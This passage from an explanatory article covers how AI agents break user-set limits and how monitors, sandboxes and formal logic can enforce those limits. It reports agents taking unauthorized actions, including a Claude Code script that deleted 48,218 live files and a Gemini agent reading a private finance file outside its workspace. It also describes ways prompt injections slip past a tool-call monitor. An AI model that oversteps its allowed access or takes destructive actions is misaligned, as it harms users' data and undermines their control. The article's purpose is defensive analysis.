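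By design, the test harness blocked no unauthorized actions, so the 19.2 percent measures how agents behave when only the instruction restrains them, which is the prompt-only level. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more violations (23.5 percent) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6 percent), so a defense against attackers alone would miss much of the problem.

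Agents that asked the user a question before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents violations, because the agents chose when to ask. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized proposal, unlike the engineer at Mergify. Since agents that asked still overstepped in about one in seven runs, a harness can't rely on the model to ask at the right moment.

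Many of the limits in these tasks are implied by the user's request, not stated as bans. If a user says "consult the forum", a monitor that enforces only stated prohibitions would let the assistant post there, while an allow list that includes reading the forum but not posting would block the post. In one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked for a sales target in its workspace, but it searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file. A sandbox limited to the workspace would have prevented this.

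### The deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which has since disappeared. Nobody has independently confirmed the extent of the loss.

The agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-option data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original environment unchanged. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror.

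Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would first delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which only 7,332 were files in the mirror. The script also destroyed much of the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent reported the damage itself, but only after the script had finished.

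Users of OpenAI's Codex have reported similar losses, also without independent confirmation. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user who had redirected standard Windows folders to a second drive reports losing about 240 GB. Another reports that Codex deleted files across the whole C: drive when asked to delete unnecessary files in a project folder.

Pinning or repeating the developer's rule would probably not have prevented the deletion of the 48,000 files. Nothing suggests that the agent had lost the instruction. It was trying to delete the copy, which was allowed, but its script failed to distinguish the copy from the original.

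An ordinary monitor of tool calls might have missed the problem too. The call only ran a script, so a filter for deletion commands would have had to inspect the script's contents. Even then, a check that compared names would have allowed the script to delete the live files, because it started in the mirror folder and every path it followed began with that folder's name. To enforce the rule, the check has to find each file's real location immediately before the file is deleted. A harness could do this with its own deletion tool that doesn't follow links, provided that the agent's scripts can't delete files any other way.

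A permission prompt would have worked only if it showed the right information. The developer would presumably have said yes to "Delete the old mirror?" A preview that listed the files' real locations, or just the number of files, would have been a better warning, because the script was about to delete more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so a person had little chance to step in once it was running. An automatic limit on deletions could have reduced the loss, but the script might have deleted some live files before reaching the limit.

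The surest protection would have been to let the agent read the live project but not change it. Windows would then have blocked each deletion there, whatever path the script took. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts file access, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. The developer could instead have run the agent under a separate Windows account with read-only access to the project.

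A check on the final reply would have come too late. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would not have prevented the violation either, but it would have made the damage reversible. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the backups along with the database.

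## Where do formal methods stop applying to natural-language instructions?

Formal methods are techniques for proving that a system satisfies a precisely stated condition. If a user says "never email anyone outside the company", a proof about that rule starts from a formula such as "always (email → internal)". The proof doesn't establish that this formula matches what the user meant.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give two reasons why classical methods don't transfer directly to AI agents: the agents behave unpredictably, and their specifications are prompts in ordinary language. A monitor solves the first problem but not the second. Four gaps separate a user's sentence from a proof:

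- Translation: the formula may differ from what the user meant.
- Vocabulary: some of the user's words, such as "condescending", have no exact test.
- Observation: the monitor may not receive the facts that determine whether the assistant has broken the rule.
- Exceptions: the user may expect the rule to give way in situations that the sentence doesn't mention.

### How accurately do models translate rules into logic?

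Researchers measure the translation gap by having models turn English sentences into linear temporal logic, the notation behind many monitors. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate each of 15 requirements from software documents five times, then judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83 percent correct, and GPT-5 mini worst, with 63 percent.

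About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The table shows the errors Newcomb and Ochoa counted, and some formulas had more than one.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 |
| A basic term is badly defined | 29 |
| The formula can be true when the system violates the requirement | 23 |
| A time operator, such as "always", is missing | 18 |
| The model defined a term and never used it | 12 |
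| A basic term contains a negation | 8 |
| The formula implies something the requirement doesn't | 7 |
| An operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

Only two of the 137 errors were in syntax, so a syntax checker would have caught almost none of them. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap between correct syntax and correct meaning with a small model, Mistral Nemo 12B. With software that enforced the syntax and supplied relevant examples, 92.8 percent of the model's formulas were well formed, but only 67.1 percent had the right meaning.

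In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the models handled simple rules well. They translated each of the three easiest requirements correctly in at least 97 percent of attempts, and one of these was a plain "always" condition like the email rule. They also translated one long requirement correctly every time, probably because it stated clearly what should happen and when it should stop. They did worst, at 17 percent, on a short requirement that allowed an action except under two conditions. Four of the six models got it wrong in all five attempts, so asking them again or taking a vote would not have helped.

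A user's rule can easily lead to the same mistake. Suppose a finance manager tells an assistant, "You can email clients, except while we're closing the books." A model might translate this as:

always (not closing → may email)

This formula applies only when the books aren't closing. While they are, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the assistant does, and the monitor lets every email through. The manager needed a different formula:

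always (closing → not email)

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues ran a much larger test in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026). They generated formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed rules, and had three models paraphrase the results, which gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The best translator, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a formula with the right meaning for 68 percent of the sentences, or 69 percent when the prompt included examples. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, but sentence length mattered much less. The largest formulas had 80 operators and terms, far more than a typical user's rule, so everyday instructions are probably easier to translate than these averages suggest.

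Some of the apparent translation errors were faults in the English. Reviewers examined the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly. They rewrote 29.3 percent of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by 9 to 11 points. They could find such faults because the benchmark started from a formula. When a user writes an instruction, there is no original formula to compare the translation with.

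Bayat and colleagues also tested instructions for a small robot vehicle. Opus 4.7 translated only 48 percent of them correctly into formulas. Their software could build a controller for 97 percent of the correct translations it supported, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula. Given a wrong formula, the same software could have built a controller that provably satisfied the formula but did not follow the instruction.

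### Does translating the formula back help?

Both this robot software and ContrAgent, the monitor by Xiao and colleagues, translate each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can check it. Bayat and colleagues use fixed templates for this. A model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the template's text. This is a sensible precaution because, when a model writes the wrong formula, its explanation may describe the intended formula instead.

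Bayat and colleagues leave the question of how many errors people catch this way to future work. Users may well miss the manager's faulty formula. Translated back, it reads, "Whenever the books are not closing, the assistant may email clients." The manager would probably agree, because that is part of what the instruction meant. The sentence omits the ban, but nothing in it draws attention to the omission.

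A concrete case would make the error more obvious, such as "The assistant is allowed to email a client while the books are closing." A harness could use a solver to find a few such cases and ask the user whether they are acceptable. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, which might also help people who can't read the notation.

Translating formal rules back into natural language doesn't reveal a rule that nobody wrote. When Xiao and colleagues applied their customer-service rules to recorded violations, the rules missed about a quarter. The researchers then gave the monitor perfect information about the most important condition, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, but detection rose only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent. The monitor was reading the events correctly, but parts of the procedure had no rule, and a reviewer would have had to notice that those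 rules were missing.

### Products that turn policies into logic

Amazon sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which combines translation with proof. A company uploads a policy document, and a language model extracts variables from it, such as an employee's length of service, and logical rules about them. When an assistant answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into values for those variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely compatible with them.

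When Amazon released the feature generally in August 2025, it advertised a best-case verification accuracy of "up to 99%". The result depends on the translations of both the policy and each answer. Amazon advises customers to review and test the extracted rules, and the service can report when an answer's translation is ambiguous. Amazon also warns that the checks don't protect against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in the model's input) and that they ignore statements the policy's variables don't cover. An answer about parental leave could therefore pass even if it also contained an insult or a false statement about something else.

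The policy engine for tool calls in Amazon's AgentCore lets developers describe a rule in English, then translates it into Cedar, a language in which each rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. Automated analysis can flag a rule that is too broad or whose conditions can never be met, but it can't detect that a consistent, enforceable rule differs from what its author intended.

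### Words that have no exact test

"Never sound condescending" is easy to translate into logic:

always (not condescending)

A formula can correctly express the instruction "never be condescending", but a monitor can't use it until something determines which replies are condescending. If the developer uses a classifier for this, the monitor can guarantee only that the user never receives a reply that the classifier labels condescending. To guarantee what the user asked for, the developer would have to assume that the classifier catches every condescending reply.

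No real classifier catches every violation, and a better proof about the monitor would not change how many it misses. Suppose the model sounds condescending in 2 percent of its replies and the classifier catches 80 percent of those. Then 0.4 percent of all replies are condescending ones that reach the user. If failures are independent, about 18 percent of 50-reply sessions contain at least one such reply.

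Even when exact tests exist, the translator has to pick the right one. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gave GPT-4o the terms it could use in each formula. The model often chose the wrong terms or invented new ones, and only 8.3 percent of its formulas had the right meaning. Examples in the prompt raised this to 14.7 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, and software can easily reject an invented term. But if the list contains both "contact" and "colleague" and the model picks the wrong one, that check won't catch the error.

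*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) likewise concludes that existing translators depend on accurately prepared input, with placeholders already in place of the concrete phrases. Having to match phrases to terms is probably also why Opus 4.7 did worse on the robot instructions than on sentences with placeholders.

An exact test can be written as ordinary code instead of a logical formula. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) had models write checkers for rules about text, such as "an email address contains exactly one @". The best Python checkers classified all the test strings correctly. Ordinary code also easily handles some text rules that logic solvers have trouble with, such as whether a word reads the same backwards. However, a Python function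 that tests one string at a time can't prove that no string satisfies a set of rules.

A short program is often a better choice than temporal logic for a rule about the form of a reply. Passing every test doesn't prove that the program is right, but users can understand the test cases, whereas they can seldom understand a formula.

### Facts that never reach the monitor

The 37 rules that Xiao and colleagues checked on τ²-bench depend only on tool names, the details of each call and the order of calls. The researchers left out rules that required facts from the company's database. For example, a monitor can't enforce a 30-day limit on returns from the return request alone, because it also needs the delivery date.

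This limit comes from the choice of what the monitor can access, not from logic. The developer could let the monitor query the database before each return, but the company would then have another program with access to customer data, and each check would take longer.

In other cases, no database contains the relevant fact. A user might say, "Don't book meetings when I'm worn out," or confirm a deletion aloud to a colleague. The monitor can't use the user's tiredness or the spoken confirmation unless someone records it.

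Information can also reach the monitor in a form it doesn't recognize. To stop prompt injection, ContrAgent checks whether a value in a tool call, such as a recipient's address, came from an untrusted source. It compares text, so it can't follow information that the model has reworded. Similarly, a filter for the rule "never tell clients our profit margin" might look for "18 percent" and miss "a little under a fifth".

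Formal methods also have a mathematical limit when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, if some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will delete a file, either. If a program deletes nothing and we add a last line that deletes a file, the new program deletes the file only if the original one finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will finish.

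A monitor that inspects scripts before they run will therefore block some harmless ones, miss some harmful ones or sometimes fail to produce a result. The theorem applies only to predictions about programs, so the operating system can still refuse a deletion when the script attempts it. This is why read-only access would have protected the 48,000 deleted files. Condescension is hard to detect for a different reason. A reply is a finished text, so checking it doesn't require predicting what a program will do, but nobody has an exact definition of condescension to test it against.

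### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

Suppose a user has told the assistant not to email anyone outside the company and is now on a long flight. The landlord writes that the office is flooding and asks whether to cut the power to the server room. The monitor correctly blocks the assistant's reply. Most users would have wanted an exception here, but few would have thought to mention it. Everyday statements depend on more conditions than anyone can list, a difficulty that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called the qualification problem.

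If the developer let the model decide what counts as an emergency, that would remove the guarantee. The rule would become "no outside email unless the model considers it urgent", and an attacker could get around it by writing a message that sounds urgent.

An exception preserves the guarantee only if the harness can check whether it applies. For example, the user could name a few emergency contacts or a deputy who can approve an email. In an unforeseen emergency, the harness can hold the email and try to reach the user. The rule will then sometimes block an email that the user would have wanted sent.

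Stating an exception in advance avoids this problem but makes the translation harder. An "allowed except" rule had the worst result of any requirement in Newcomb and Ochoa's test. The harness should therefore check stated exceptions with concrete cases before relying on them.

Users also expect some rules to cover more than they literally say. Someone who bans emails to outsiders would presumably object if the assistant posted the same text on a public website. A monitor that enforces only the literal rule would allow the post.

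### The four rules at the boundary

ContrAgent's list of about twenty predicates gives a practical idea of how much of each example rule a program can express.

A user might ask for replies of at most 100 words. ContrAgent has a predicate for the number of words in a reply, so the rule becomes "always (words ≤ 100)". Once someone has defined what counts as a word, the rule poses no further problems of translation or vocabulary, and the harness can count the words because it has the whole reply. The only remaining problem is exceptions, since the user may want more than 100 words when the assistant has to explain a dangerous drug interaction or list 40 references.

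The rule "No email outside the company" needs only one predicate, which tests whether all the values in a field belong to an approved set. The formula is short, and the models in the translation tests usually handled short formulas well. The harder problems concern facts and exceptions. For example, an internal address may automatically forward mail to someone outside, and the monitor can't detect this without access to the forwarding settings.

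The instruction "Delete nothing until I confirm" is hard to formalize because of the word "confirm". ContrAgent can check whether the user's message matches a pattern, but a pattern that looks for "yes" would also match "Yes, but leave the invoices alone." A confirmation button next to a list of the files to be deleted avoids having to interpret a reply. Deletions inside scripts remain hard to predict.

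Checking the instruction "Never sound condescending" requires a test for tone, and no predicate in the list provides one. The harness may also lack relevant facts, such as how much the user knows. The rule also has exceptions, such as when a user asks for a parody of a pompous professor.

### Replacing a vague rule with a stricter one

A developer can sometimes replace a rule that code can't test with a stricter one that it can. If each rule is written as the set of traces that obey it, a replacement *S* is stricter than the user's rule *R* if *S* ⊆ *R*, so every session that obeys *S* also obeys *R*.

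| What the user says | Rule that code can check | Is it stricter? | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep replies short | At most 100 words | Yes, if the user considers 100 words short | Longer answers to questions that need them |
| Don't email outsiders | Email only these 12 addresses | Yes, if all 12 reach only insiders | Email to other colleagues until someone adds them |
| Ask before deleting | Delete only files that the user has ticked in a list | Yes, if the assistant has no other way to delete | Approval in conversation |
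| Don't reveal anything confidential | Send nothing after opening a file in the confidential folder | Yes, if all confidential material is in that folder and the assistant can't carry it into another session | All messages for the rest of the session, including harmless ones |
| Never sound condescending | Never write "obviously", "simply" or "as I said" | No | Harmless uses of those words, with no guarantee about tone |

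When *R* is vague, nobody can prove that *S* ⊆ *R*, so a person has to judge whether the replacement is strict enough. They can do this once, with time to think, which is better than relying on a classifier to judge every reply.

The word list in the last row isn't stricter, because an assistant can avoid all three expressions and still talk down to the user.

A checkable rule that would prevent condescension is hard to find. Even a rule that limited the assistant to sentences a person had approved could fail, because "Well done!" might please a beginner but annoy an expert. Requiring the assistant to return the requested file without comment would come close to preventing condescension, but the user could no longer have a conversation with the assistant.

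### How many real rules can code decide?

The rules that people have given chatbots provide a rough idea. To enter the pool of *SEQUOR*, a rule from a real conversation had to pass three filters, each with 100 tasks:

1. Each of three LLM judges found that it applied to at least 70 percent of the tasks. This removed rules such as "Your answer must include a Python function definition."
2. According to each judge, models broke it in at least 70 percent of their replies when nobody had stated it. This removed rules such as "Answer in proper English."
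3. The judges agreed on whether a reply followed it in at least 70 percent of the tasks. This removed rules such as "Write a creative response."

A rule that code can't test could still pass, as "All responses must be snarky" did. The size of the final pool, 1,446 rules, doesn't show what share of users' rules is subjective, because the researchers also removed near-duplicates, unsafe rules and rules in other languages. They had also excluded rules about content from the start.

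*SEQUOR* lists 50 of the surviving rules as examples. By a rough count, ordinary code could check about a dozen, such as "Write 2 paragraphs" or a ban on the word "and". Another dozen would need language software that sometimes makes mistakes, such as a language detector for "Communicate completely in Dutch" or a pronunciation dictionary for rhymes. The remaining half depend mostly on style, tone or character, such as "Write a teasing reply".

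This suggests that code could check compliance with about a quarter of the rules people set for a chatbot's style and format, and up to half with help from imperfect language software. The true share may be lower, because the third filter removed the rules that judges found hardest to agree on. The 50 examples may also be unrepresentative, because the conversations date from 2023 and come from public demonstration sites, where many people were experimenting.

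Those chatbots also couldn't send email or delete files, so the sample contains no rules about such actions. Rules that name a tool, a recipient or an amount are probably much easier to formalize. Weng and colleagues found that open-source agents enforce most of their developers' constraints in code, but developers, unlike ordinary users, choose constraints with their program in mind.

### Is it enough to check actions?

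Some researchers would accept these limits and focus on actions. Xiao and colleagues argue that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through its tool calls, and that the irreversible harms they want to prevent happen through those calls. On this view, a monitor that checks tool calls covers what matters most, and an occasional lapse in tone is tolerable.

ContrAgent's results on R-Judge give this view some support. R-Judge contains 571 records of agents at work, 301 of them unsafe. ContrAgent found 87 percent of the unsafe records, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. Its combined score on these two measures was 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for GPT-4o as a judge. The records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant rather than the procedure the agent followed. AgentAuditor, which uses an LLM judge with a memory of earlier cases, did better than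 ContrAgent.

The prompt-injection test shows the limitation more clearly. In 82 percent of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some attacks distracted it from its task, and others made it give the attacker's answer in its reply. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call in which every value was legitimate, so the monitor had no suspicious value to detect.

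Those who consider action checks too narrow can also point out that people act on what an assistant writes. An assistant that tells a patient to double a dose can cause harm without making a tool call. An email to an approved colleague can pass every check on its recipients and still contain a false accusation. The rules in *SEQUOR* also show that many user requests concern how a reply reads.

The argument for checking actions is convincing for rules about where a message goes, which files change and how much money the assistant spends. For most rules about tone, an LLM judge that sometimes errs is an acceptable substitute, because one bad reply does little damage. The difficult rules depend on meaning and can lead to serious harm when broken, such as "Don't reveal anything confidential." For these, the user may have to accept a stricter rule that either keeps the confidential files out of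 the assistant's reach or requires a person to read each message before it goes out.
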